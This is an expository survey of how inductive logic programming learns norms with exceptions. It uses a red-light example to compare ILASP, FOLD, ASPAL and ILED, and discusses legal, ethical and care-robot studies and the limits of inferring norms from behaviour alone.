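|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 49% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 64% |

These figures cover only single features. FOLD can also combine features, such as "has a roof rack and a dented door", which makes an accidental fit more likely.

ILASP's score does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, since a condition counts as one literal whether the user declares three predicates or a thousand. In a measure based on bits, a condition takes more bits to specify when there are more predicates to choose from. With three violators among the 42 vehicles without sirens, an exception that correctly describes two of them saves about 8.2 bits. Specifying one condition from 103 predicates, each of which may be negated, takes 7.7 bits, so the exception still saves about 0.5 bits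 overall. With 1,003 predicates it takes 11 bits, which is more than the exception saves.

Pruning, the most common remedy, removes conditions or rules that contribute too little. Wielinga and Heyninck note that FOLD-R++ can prune exceptions as well as general rules. FOLD-SE's `tail` similarly sets a minimum number of examples for each rule. An early system by Raymond Mooney and Dirk Ourston changed a rule only if the change corrected more than one example. Law and colleagues object that in a large data set, two wrong examples may well fit the same description. A higher minimum would deal with that, but it would also remove more of the rare but real exceptions.

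Held-out data are better at exposing chance patterns than patterned errors. If roof racks have nothing to do with stopping, about 39 of every 42 new vehicles with roof racks will stop, and an exception for them will be wrong 93% of the time. But the held-out set has to contain enough relevant cases. If we set aside 12 of the original 60 road users at random, there is a 15% chance that none of them has a siren on. In that case, the test would provide no evidence for or against the siren exception.

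Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, used new cases to test exceptions written by language models. Each of the 600 problems gave a model several worlds of nine to 12 objects and a default that some of the objects violated. The model had to write a single definition of "abnormal" that removed the conflicts in every world. Calling everything abnormal would do this, so Batzoglou also counted how many exceptions each definition made beyond the minimum necessary.

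Of the eleven models tested, the strongest of those that usually gave valid definitions made about 1 to 1.5 unnecessary exceptions per world. On new worlds, this number roughly doubled in two of the three versions of the task. In the third version, where a definition had to work however the unrecorded facts turned out, many definitions that had worked on the original worlds failed on new ones. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but it wrote very long definitions that often failed on new worlds. One would expect this if a model described the particular objects it had seen instead of finding what they have in common. Batzoglou did not test ILASP or FOLD on these problems.

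Users can also limit the hypothesis space before learning starts. Some limits remove no useful rules. For CAVIAR, Law and colleagues excluded rules that required two people to be both close together and far apart, which, along with other restrictions, reduced the space to 3,370 rules. Removing whole predicates is riskier. Cutting the irrelevant features from 1,000 to 20 would lower the chance of a false exception in the last column of the table from 64% to 2%, but a user who does not yet know why some vehicles drive through the light might remove `siren` along with irrelevant features such as roof racks.

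## Which norms have been learned with these methods?

Researchers have used these methods to learn rules for file sharing, customer service, care homes and criminal law. In almost all of this work, each example is labelled with somebody's judgement of whether an action was acceptable, but the labels in the red-light data record only whether each road user stopped.

Verdicts make the task easier. Suppose a traffic officer reviews the 60 cases and marks only v40 as a violation. The facts about who stopped now belong to the background knowledge, and the predicate to learn is `violates`. One rule fits all 60 verdicts:

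```
violates(X) :- vehicle(X), not stops(X), not siren(X).
```

v40 is now neither noise nor an exception, but the only example of what the norm forbids. The officer also accepted that the eight vehicles with sirens drove through, so the labels now contain a judgment that their exception is justified. FOLD's steps lead to an equivalent program that names nobody. ILASP is certain to learn the rule only if v40 has a penalty of at least 5, because the rule has four literals and would otherwise score no better than an empty program.

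### Repairing written norms

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) starts from norms that a designer has already written and repairs them when they lead to the wrong verdicts. The example is a system in which agents share the blocks of a file. An agent who has downloaded a block must share one before downloading another. An agent who breaks this rule commits a violation and loses the power to download. VIPs may download without restriction.

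The designer supplies a use case, which is a sequence of events together with the outcome that the norms should produce. Here it consists of six downloads by Alice, Bob and Charlie. Charlie, a VIP, downloads twice without sharing anything in between, which is acceptable. Alice's last download is a violation. One of the written rules gets Charlie wrong:

```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
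    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).
```

Under this rule, when agent X downloads any block B at time I, X loses permission to download another block B2. Another rule restores the permission when X shares something. Neither rule has a condition about VIPs, so Charlie's second download counts as a violation.

The repair has three steps.

1. Give every condition in the rules a switch that can turn it off, and add the condition `not exception(...)` to every rule.
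2. Run ASPAL, an earlier learner that, like ILASP1, turns the learning task into an answer set program. It looks for the smallest set of changes that produces all the outcomes the designer asked for. It may switch off conditions, define exceptions or add new rules.
3. Write the result as ordinary rules again, without the switches.

For the rule above, ASPAL learns that the exception applies to VIPs. The repaired rule is:

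```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I), not isVIP(X).
```

The written norms also contained a typing error, a misnamed variable in the rule that defines a download. ASPAL's first repair deleted the faulty condition. That satisfied the use case, which listed four downloads that should not be violations and one that should. But the new rule implied that every agent was constantly downloading every block that anybody held, which produced unwanted violations at every step. The designer noticed them and made the use case stricter, so that Alice's last download had to be the only violation. ASPAL then took 23 seconds to correct the variable, keep the exception for VIPs and add a missing rule that defines misuse.

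Charlie's second download was enough for ASPAL to learn an exception for all VIPs, much as one example of an ambulance is enough for FOLD. The designer already knew that VIPs were exempt, and the background knowledge already contained `isVIP`, so ASPAL only had to find where in the rules the exemption belonged.

Corapi and colleagues checked the repaired norms on the use case that had guided the repair, and report no test on other sequences of events. They proved that the method converges on the intended norms if the permitted rules can express them and the designer supplies a complete set of use cases. This assumes that every verdict in the use cases is right, since ASPAL has to satisfy them all. The researchers left to future work the option of giving use cases different levels of confidence.

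### Exceptions in court decisions

A court case can reveal an exception that nobody thought of when writing the rule, and a later case can reveal an exception to that exception. In *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, Athakravi, Law and colleagues (2015) build nested rules from such a sequence. They represent each case as a set of factors with a judgment. In their example, the question is whether a seller deprived a buyer of what the buyer was entitled to.

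| Case | Factors | Was the buyer deprived? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | none | no |
| 1 | delivered on time | no |
| 2 | delivered on time, damaged | yes |
| 3 | delivered on time, damaged, repairable, buyer set a deadline for repair, repaired in time | no |

The method looks for pairs of cases in which one has all the factors of the other and more, but the opposite judgment. The extra factors then become the conditions of an exception. If several cases overturn the same judgment, the method ignores those that merely add factors to another case that already overturns it. With the predicates written out in full, the result is:

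```
not_deprived :- not ab0.
ab0 :- on_time, damaged, not ab1.
ab1 :- repairable, deadline_set, repaired_in_time.
```

Suppose a new buyer also receives damaged but repairable goods on time and sets a deadline, but the seller never repairs them. The program derives that the seller deprived the buyer, because `ab1` holds only if all three of its conditions are met.

A learner biased toward short programs might produce a different outcome in this case, because any one of the three conditions in `ab1` is enough to fit the past cases. If it kept only `repairable`, the seller would win without having repaired anything. Keeping every factor avoids that mistake, but it also leaves punctual delivery as a condition of `ab0`, although punctuality has no obvious connection with the damage. If the goods arrive both damaged and late, `ab0` does not apply, and the program wrongly classifies the buyer as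 not deprived of anything.

Athakravi and colleagues measured how long the method takes and proved that the program always gives the judgment that their definitions predict. They did not report how often its judgments match those of real courts on new cases. The method also requires that cases with the same factors have the same judgment, so it could not accept the original red-light data because of v40.

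Real courts do not always meet this requirement. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code and some past judgments, and found two courts that disagreed about whether neck pain is an illness. Italy's highest court ruled in 2008 that it is, while a court in Bari ruled in 2022 that it is merely pain. The difference matters because causing an illness can count as personal injury. By legal tradition, higher courts take precedence over lower ones and recent rulings over older ones, but here the two principles conflict. The program therefore reports a contradiction and leaves the decision to the user, rather than treating either ruling as noise or an exception.

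To learn new rules, Dovier and colleagues used version 4 of ILASP. They took judgments from two legal databases and encoded them by hand, with about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. One of the learned rules is:

```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

It means that anyone who slaps another person does them damage, and it has no exception. The exceptions in the system come from people. For example, the team wrote this rule from the articles on theft:

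```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

R is the offender, V the victim and C the stolen object. Snatching the object is snatch theft unless the offender was violent towards the victim, in which case it is robbery. The team did not use ILASP to learn such rules because the legal code defines them precisely. When the encoded law could not accommodate a real case, the team examined the problem and typically added a condition such as `not exception(...)` by hand.

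People also did much of the work of choosing the candidate rules. For theft and robbery, ILASP chose from a list of only 11 rules, which allows 2,048 possible programs. For beatings and personal injury, the team tried both a list of 21 rules and a space of 93,996 rules generated from mode declarations. ILASP took 0.24 seconds with the list and over nine minutes with the larger space. For some other groups of articles, mode declarations would have needed more memory than the computer had.

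The paper reports these times but not ILASP's accuracy on unseen judgments. It mentions that ILASP can use penalties to handle wrong examples, but describes no experiment with them. One of the encoded judgments would have been a natural test, because its facts activated the rule for robbery but the court had convicted the offender of snatch theft. The system marks this as a contradiction, whereas a learner with penalties could have treated the verdict as an error or looked for an exception that explained it.

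More data of this kind may follow, since language models can now extract rules from judgments. But in *Legal Rule Induction* (2025), Fan, Zheng and colleagues describe learning legal rules from court decisions as understudied.

### Rules from a trainer's verdicts

Companies' codes of conduct contain principles such as honesty and confidentiality, which are too general to settle particular cases. Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and their co-workers have tried to learn more specific rules from examples that a person has judged. They chose non-monotonic learning because ethical rules have exceptions.

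Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, used XHAIL to learn when an employee's answer to a customer is unethical. In one example, an employee praises a product as environmentally friendly although this is irrelevant to what the customer asked. XHAIL received three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, and in 1.7 seconds it learned:

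```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

In words, a sensitive slogan is unethical unless it is relevant. But the five answers do not support the exception. All three unethical answers contain an irrelevant slogan, and both acceptable answers are relevant and contain no slogan, so the shorter rule "sensitive slogans are unethical" fits the answers equally well. Showing that relevance matters would require an acceptable answer with a relevant slogan.

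In a later example with better data, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (*Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, 2020) teach a customer service chatbot that a claim about a product, such as "this is a healthy way to lose weight", needs a scientific certificate. Their learner, ILED, takes the cases one at a time and revises its rule whenever a new verdict contradicts it.

| Case | Makes a claim? | Certificate? | Trainer's verdict | Rule after this case |
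|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | every answer is unethical |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | unchanged |
| 3 | no | yes | acceptable | answers without a certificate are unethical |
| 4 | yes | yes | acceptable | unchanged |
| 5 | no | no | acceptable | claims without a certificate are unethical |

The final rule is:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), claim(X), notverifiedcertificate(X).
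```

The background knowledge defines `notverifiedcertificate` by negation as failure, so a claim is unethical unless a certificate is on record. This time the cases do support the exception, because case 4 differs from cases 1 and 2 only in having a certificate. But the five cases include every combination of the two features, so any new answer described in this vocabulary would match a training case and could not test the rule. The researchers had also written the same rule themselves earlier in the paper, as an illustration.

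The learned norm depends on the trainer, who may depart from the ethical code. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi write that it is unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad. In the fourth of their six training cases, however, the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. After this case, ILED therefore learns that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief, but learns no separate rule against exploiting emotions.

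Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, apply the approach to an imaginary robot named Hal in a care home. A resident asks Hal to fetch insulin from another resident, Dave, and Hal asks a human teacher whether this is acceptable. The teacher points out that Dave may be diabetic and need it. From six cases, three of them involving people known not to be diabetic, XHAIL learns:

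```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom,V1,V2) :- person(V1), time(V2),
                                    not notdiabetic(V1,V2).
```

Under the learned rule, taking insulin from somebody is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic at that time. Hal therefore refuses when the records are incomplete, which is safer for Dave. If the condition were `diabetic(V1,V2)` instead, Hal would take the insulin whenever nobody had recorded a diagnosis. The learned rule has no exception for an emergency because neither the cases nor the vocabulary includes one.

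A second rule in the same paper forbids helping residents with COVID-19 to leave their rooms. The paper concludes that Hal will refuse to take Sara, a resident who tested positive two days earlier, to the gym. This conclusion does not follow from the printed rule, which requires a positive result at the time of the outing, and nothing in the printed background knowledge makes a result still count at later times. In one training case, the teacher even accepts an outing one time step after a positive result.

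*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes earlier systems that learned which duty should prevail when duties conflict. MedEthEx, for example, gives advice on medical dilemmas, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Each of its training cases includes scores from −2 to 2 for how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and a label for the ethically preferable action. An exception in such a system is a case in which one duty outweighs another. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can score duties this way, and prefer to learn directly from the facts of each case.

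They also criticise statistical learners for not distinguishing exceptions from noise. Their own examples do not test whether XHAIL or ILED can do this, because no verdict in them is meant to be wrong.

### Driving rules and access policies

Traffic rules have the same form as the red-light norm, but people have often written them by hand. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) lists 35 driving rules, with defaults and exceptions for each action. One default has the car turn right at a green light if the plan is to enter the right lane and the path is clear. An exception prevents the car from accelerating when it is approaching a red light. Programs in this form would suit FOLD or ILASP, but *AUTO-DISCERN* does not learn any of its rules from examples.

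*Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2023) learns rules for safe, efficient and smooth highway driving. It uses Popper, which cannot learn abnormality predicates. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues use inductive logic programming to explain the decisions of an agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). These rules describe what the agent does, so they describe a norm only to the extent that training made the agent follow it.

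The access-control experiment that D'Asaro reran with FastLAS comes closest to a full test of a learned norm. Its labels are verdicts, hundreds of decisions to grant or refuse a request, and it tested the learned policies on new requests. But refusals were rare, so the high F1 scores revealed little about how well the policies predicted them. Testing a norm can run into the same problem if almost everybody complies, because a rule that never finds a violation will then be right nearly all the time.

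### How much could the data test?

The table compares the studies that give enough detail about their examples.

| Study | Learner | Source of the verdicts | Judged cases | Reported evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corapi and colleagues, file sharing | ASPAL | the designer | 6 downloads | the same use case |
| Athakravi and colleagues, damaged goods | their own answer set programs | past judgments | 3 and a default | running time and a proof |
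| Dyoub and colleagues, slogans | XHAIL | a user | 5 | running time |
| Dyoub and colleagues, false beliefs | ILED | a trainer | 6 | none |
| Dyoub and colleagues, certificates | ILED | a trainer | 5 | none |
| Dyoub and colleagues, insulin | XHAIL | a teacher | 6 | none |
| Dovier and colleagues, Italian crimes | ILASP 4 | courts | about 22 per group, up to 70 | running time |

In every study in the table, the learner uses verdicts rather than plain records of what people did. It never has to work out whether a departure from the usual pattern was permitted, because the label already contains the answer. The studies show that the methods can put a permitted exception into a readable rule, sometimes after a single example. They provide little evidence that the learned rules would match the same judge's verdicts on new cases.

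None of these studies reports adding wrong verdicts to see whether the exception survives. With so few cases, one mistake can remove it. If the trainer had wrongly judged case 4, the claim with a certificate, to be unethical, the rule "all claims are unethical" would fit all five verdicts, and the exception for certificates would disappear. Penalties would not bring it back, because the wrong rule is shorter than the right one and makes no errors on these verdicts.

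The insulin data would be more robust to a wrong verdict. The three people known not to be diabetic have the same description apart from their names and the times, so a wrong verdict about one of them would conflict with two correct ones. A learner with high enough penalties could keep the exception and leave the wrong verdict unexplained. Even if the officer at the red light mistakenly marked one of the eight vehicles with sirens as a violator, ILASP with a penalty of 5 would still learn the right rule, because the other seven support it. In the examples by designers and trainers, no exception has more than three supporting cases, and the exception for relevant slogans has none.

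## Can behaviour alone show that an exception is justified?

Behaviour alone cannot show that an exception is justified, because a permitted exception and a common violation can produce the same data. A learner that sees only which drivers stopped at a red light can learn what drivers usually do, but not what they ought to do.

*On Hart's Ways* (Finnis, 2007) quotes a passage in which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart uses a red light to explain the difference. Someone who merely watches the traffic may see the light only as a sign that drivers will stop, while the drivers see it as a signal *for* them to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. The rules that FOLD and ILASP learn from the red-light data are like the watcher's, in that they predict whether drivers will stop but don't give a reason for stopping.

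Hart also asked how a social rule differs from a habit that most people share. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, lists three differences. People criticise those who break a rule, they regard that criticism as legitimate, and they treat the rule as a common standard, whereas they can share a habit without noticing it. None of this appears in a table of who stopped. A legal rule can exist even if people don't regularly follow it. Jaywalking may be illegal in a town where everybody does it, because officials accept a more basic rule about what counts as law.

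### Two theories about the taxis

Suppose again that eight taxis join the 60 road users and five of them drive through the light. Perhaps taxis are exempt. We can write that theory as:

```
obliged(X)   :- vehicle(X), not siren(X), not taxi(X).
stops(X)     :- obliged(X).
violation(X) :- obliged(X), not stops(X).
```

Or perhaps taxis have to stop, and usually do not:

```
obliged(X)   :- vehicle(X), not siren(X).
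stops(X)     :- obliged(X), not taxi(X).
violation(X) :- obliged(X), not stops(X).
```

The theories differ only in where `not taxi(X)` appears. If we replace `obliged(X)` in the second line with its definition, both theories give the rule that ILASP learned from these data, which is that vehicles stop unless they are taxis or have a siren on.

The two theories therefore make the same prediction about every road user, and both are wrong about v40 and the three taxis that stopped. Watching another thousand taxis would not distinguish between them. Adding probabilities would not help either, since either theory could include the fact that five taxis in eight drive through.

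They do differ on who broke the norm, which we can see by replacing the predictions about `stops` with the observer's record. If taxis are exempt, v40 is the only violator; otherwise there are six.

The condition `not siren(X)` can move in the same way, which makes four theories:

| Who is exempt | Violators in the record | Length | Wrong about `stops` | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens and taxis | v40 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
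| Sirens only | v40 and 5 taxis | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Taxis only | v40 and 8 vehicles with sirens | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Nobody | all 14 vehicles that did not stop | 9 | 4 | 13 |

ILASP would have no basis for choosing any of them over the others. The single rule it learned from behaviour, which had a score of 8, contains nothing about obligation.

A different vocabulary could break the tie. Suppose the background knowledge includes `private_car`, which is true of v1 to v40. The theory that exempts both sirens and taxis then needs only seven literals, because `obliged(X) :- private_car(X)` is enough, while the theory that exempts only sirens needs eight. This difference doesn't show that taxis may drive through red lights, because a short description is evidence only that the cases have something in common.

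In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result about what people want. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents the person's aims, and a planner, which turns those aims into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

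The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the true one, because some very simple explanations fit any behaviour. For example, the person might want nothing and act that way regardless, or might want to do exactly what they do. An explanation can also be reversed, so that the person has the opposite aims and pursues them as badly as possible. The reversed explanation fits the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

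The argument about simplicity depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined. The argument is also about aims rather than norms. Still, the same difficulty arises with the taxis, where obligation replaces the reward function and compliance replaces the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and conclude that a learner needs some normative assumptions that observation cannot supply.

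### What fines can add

One such assumption is that people tend to punish violations. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further, counting an action as normative if a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it. On Hart's account, a fine or rebuke is weaker evidence, because a social rule also requires people to accept the criticism as legitimate. On both accounts, a learner needs to know how others responded to the drivers as well as what the drivers did.

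Suppose the police fined v40 and three of the five taxis that drove through, but none of the eight drivers with sirens. We give ILASP the record of who stopped and the rule for `violation` as background knowledge. Each fine counts as a label for `violation`, and ILASP has to learn `obliged`. With a penalty of 5, the candidates score as follows. The last column shows the scores if the police had fined only two taxis.

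| Who has to stop | Length | Score, 3 taxis fined | Score, 2 taxis fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Taxis only | 2 | 17 | 22 |
| All vehicles | 2 | 52 | 57 |
| Vehicles without a siren | 3 | 13 | 18 |
| Vehicles without a siren, except taxis | 4 | 19 | 14 |

With three fines, ILASP learns that taxis have to stop:

```
obliged(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X).
```

ILASP had learned a rule with `not taxi(X)` from behaviour alone. Adding the fines removes the apparent exemption for taxis and keeps the one for sirens. But if one officer had looked away and fined only two taxis, ILASP would have exempted taxis again.

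The result is so fragile because a missing fine counts as much as a fine. That makes little sense if the police often miss violations but rarely fine innocent drivers. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, treat the two differently. Their method compares each possible norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and uses these probabilities of a punishment:

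- after a violation: u + (1 − u) × o × s
- without a violation: u

Here u is the chance of an undeserved punishment, o is the chance that somebody observes a violation, and s is the chance that the observer punishes it. Suppose u is 0.01 and the police catch and fine half of all violators, so o × s is 0.5. Each fined taxi then multiplies the odds of an obligation over an exemption by 50.5, and each taxi that drives through without a fine halves them.

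| Taxis fined, out of 5 | What the fines favour |
|---|---|
| 3 | obligation, by about 32,000 to 1 |
| 2 | obligation, by about 320 to 1 |
| 1 | obligation, by about 3 to 1 |
| 0 | exemption, by 32 to 1 |

Two fines are now plenty. The eight drivers with sirens, none of them fined, favour an exemption for sirens by 256 to 1.

Patchy enforcement does the most to weaken the evidence for exemptions. If the police caught only 5% of violators, the odds in favour of the siren exemption would fall from 256 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, because all eight violators would probably have escaped a fine even without an exemption.

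Bias is harder to deal with. If officers never fine taxi drivers because they know them personally, the learner will infer an exemption that does not exist, and more data will make it more confident. Now suppose taxis are exempt, but officers dislike them and wrongly fine 40% of those that drive through. A learner using this rate would calculate that three fines favour an obligation by only 1.3 to 1. A learner that assumed a 1% rate of undeserved fines would calculate 32,000 to 1. Cranefield and colleagues use the same rates for the whole population, so their model cannot represent a bias against one group.

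In their experiments, simulated agents moved around a network of 35 places. The norms required or prohibited visits to certain places, sometimes only after the agent had visited another place. The learner also had access to the routes the agents could have taken, so it could learn from the ones they avoided. After 20 observations, it planned its own routes using the 18 most likely norms. In the table, precision is the share of routes it classified as acceptable that were acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable routes that it identified.

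| Chance that an agent ignored the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

Two earlier methods, one based on sanctions and the other on what agents avoid, had precision and recall close to zero by this point in nearly every setting. However, the norms were written in a form that suited the new method. The new method still performed well when violations were common, but the simulated enforcers caught and punished 98% of violations, so the experiments provide little evidence about inconsistent enforcement. None of the norms had an "unless" clause.

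*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) studies agents that all see the same record of sanctions, as they might through gossip or a database shared by self-driving cars. Such a record would show each learner sanctions it had not seen itself, but any bias in the sanctions would reach every learner.

### Verdicts, reasons and known norms

A verdict is more direct than a fine, and we can choose which cases to ask about. A verdict on v40 would be useless, since all four theories classify v40 as a violator. We could identify one theory by asking whether a taxi that drove through broke the rule and whether an ambulance did. Even with a penalty of 1, each answer would add a point to the scores of the two theories that contradict it.

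This assumes that people answer the question we meant to ask. *Excuse Validation*, by Turri and Blouw, reports seven experiments about people who broke a rule through no fault of their own. Roughly half of participants denied that any rule had been broken. Suppose a taxi driver runs a red light because the brakes fail. A judge who wants to avoid blaming the driver may answer "no violation", and a learner would take that answer as evidence of an exemption. It would be safer to ask separately whether the driver broke the rule and whether the driver was to blame.

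The law also influences people's moral verdicts. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which participants rated the same action as more wrong when told it was illegal. A learner that receives both the text of a law and people's moral verdicts should therefore not treat them as independent evidence.

The choice of cases also affects how widely people apply a rule. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw examples of violations of an unfamiliar rule in unfamiliar groups. Their conclusions about whom the rule covered depended on the examples and on what they knew about the relevant social categories. If every violation in the sample involves a taxi, for example, a learner might reasonably suspect that the rule applies only to taxis.

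Drivers' own reasons can point to a theory that nobody had considered. If all five taxi drivers were taking injured passengers to hospital, and the records include a predicate `emergency` that is true only of those five, ILASP would learn:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X), not emergency(X).
```

This scores 5, compared with 8 for the rule that exempts taxis. But `in_a_hurry` would also score 5 if all five drivers had given that reason instead. A reason can explain why somebody drove through but fail to justify it, and drivers who expect a fine have a motive to invent a good reason, so somebody still has to judge which reasons are acceptable.

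If we already know the norm, we can put it in the background knowledge. Suppose the traffic code exempts vehicles with sirens and nobody else. Given this definition of `obliged`, ILASP learns:

```
stops(X) :- obliged(X), not taxi(X).
```

The pattern among taxis remains, but it now describes poor compliance, and the program counts the five taxis as violators. This works only if the code is the norm we want. In the town where everybody jaywalks, the legal rule and the accepted practice differ, and the user has to decide which one the learner should follow.

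We could also give less weight to unreliable people. Suppose the five taxi drivers who ran the light have convictions for dangerous driving. If every road user has a penalty of 2, the rule for `stops` that exempts taxis wins by 12 points to 15. If we lower the penalty to 1 for those five drivers, the rule without the exemption wins by 10 points to 12. However, the convictions are also verdicts about behaviour, only earlier behaviour. If we called the drivers unreliable merely because they ran this light, we would be assuming the answer.

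Cranefield and colleagues suggest a similar use of trust as future work, and would also apply it to agents that punish. An agent that often punished trustworthy agents would lose influence. This could help with the officers who dislike taxis, if the learner had another way to find out that the taxi drivers were trustworthy.

### When do people accept a broken rule?

People can judge exceptions they have never seen before, so they must use something other than how often each exception occurs. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and analysed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer has dropped a spoon and wants another. In a different scenario,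 a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar.

Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person who cut, the others in the queue, and everyone if all people in that situation did the same. Half gave their verdicts first and half gave their estimates first, but the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts.

A learner might propose the default "do not cut in line, unless you want something other than the main service". That would excuse the customer with the spoon but not the diabetic. Awad and colleagues found that this rule could not explain the verdicts, which did not divide neatly into scenarios everyone accepted and scenarios everyone rejected. The verdicts correlated most strongly with estimates of what would happen if everyone did it. This does not prove that participants reasoned that way, and the study describes what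 people accept rather than what is right.

*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) investigates the same question in a virtual world where agents queue for water. Participants judge agents that leave the queue to get water faster. To ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do so, participants have to imagine a situation they have not observed.

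This is awkward for a learner that relies on the record of who stopped. The consequences would be acceptable if every ambulance with its siren on went through red lights, however few ambulances appear in the data, but the junction might become dangerous if every taxi did the same. FOLD and ILASP can use such a judgement only if somebody supplies it as a fact or a verdict.

### When regularity is a fair guide

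People often learn norms by watching others, and an artificial learner can do the same if most people comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a learner on that assumption. It observed three experienced agents that collected apples, cleaned a river and followed up to five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. The learner was given the agents' goal of collecting apples, so an agent passing some by was evidence of a norm.

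With all five norms in force, the learner found 83% of them within 300 steps, without observing any punishment. But only 32% of the rules it accepted as norms were among the five. Some of the others overlapped with real norms, and some were just regularities in the agents' behaviour. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty, and the learner inferred that moving about while the river was very dirty was forbidden. The learner also remained doubtful about a real norm, one agent's duty to pay another, because the first agent often struggled to catch up with the second.

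Knowing what agents want could help a little with the taxis. The three that stopped lost time, so if drivers want to save time, their stopping is some evidence of an obligation. The evidence is weak because an exempt driver might also stop to let crossing traffic pass.

For ILASP, the break-even rule tells us exactly when a rule learned from behaviour will match the norm. In any group that the learner can describe, n members depart from the default and m follow it. As before, w is the penalty and k the number of extra literals. Four conditions are enough:

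1. People follow the default because of a norm, and enough of them follow it for ILASP to learn it.
2. In every group that the norm covers, (n − m)w < k.
3. In every group with permission to depart, (n − m)w > k.
4. The background knowledge can describe every permitted group, and the records are accurate.

If we assume that the first condition holds, the original red-light data meet the others. Of the 40 vehicles without sirens, 39 comply and only v40 departs. All eight vehicles with sirens depart, and the data include the siren. We can then fairly read the learned rule as the norm and v40 as a violator.

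The second condition fails if a group breaks the rule together. Engel found in *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* that people break rules more often, and more seriously, when they learn that their peers do. In a follow-up with imaginary cases, the effect was strongest for speeding. Taxi drivers who see one another run red lights could therefore produce a pattern even if they have no exemption.

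Even without such influence, the second condition can fail by chance. *Why people follow rules* reports experiments with 14,034 participants in total, in which 30% to 45% of people broke an arbitrary and costly rule when they were alone and anonymous. If taxi drivers broke the red-light rule at those rates, the chance that at least five out of eight would drive through would be between 6% and 26%.

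The third condition fails if people rarely use a permission. Suppose eight buses are allowed through the light, but only three go through. ILASP will not learn an exemption for buses, and a reader will mistake those three drivers for violators.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the second and third conditions hold, because checking them requires knowing which groups have permission. For the taxis, n − m is 2 and k is 1. If taxis are exempt, the third condition holds and the learned exemption is correct, but if they are not, the second condition fails and the same exemption is a mistake.
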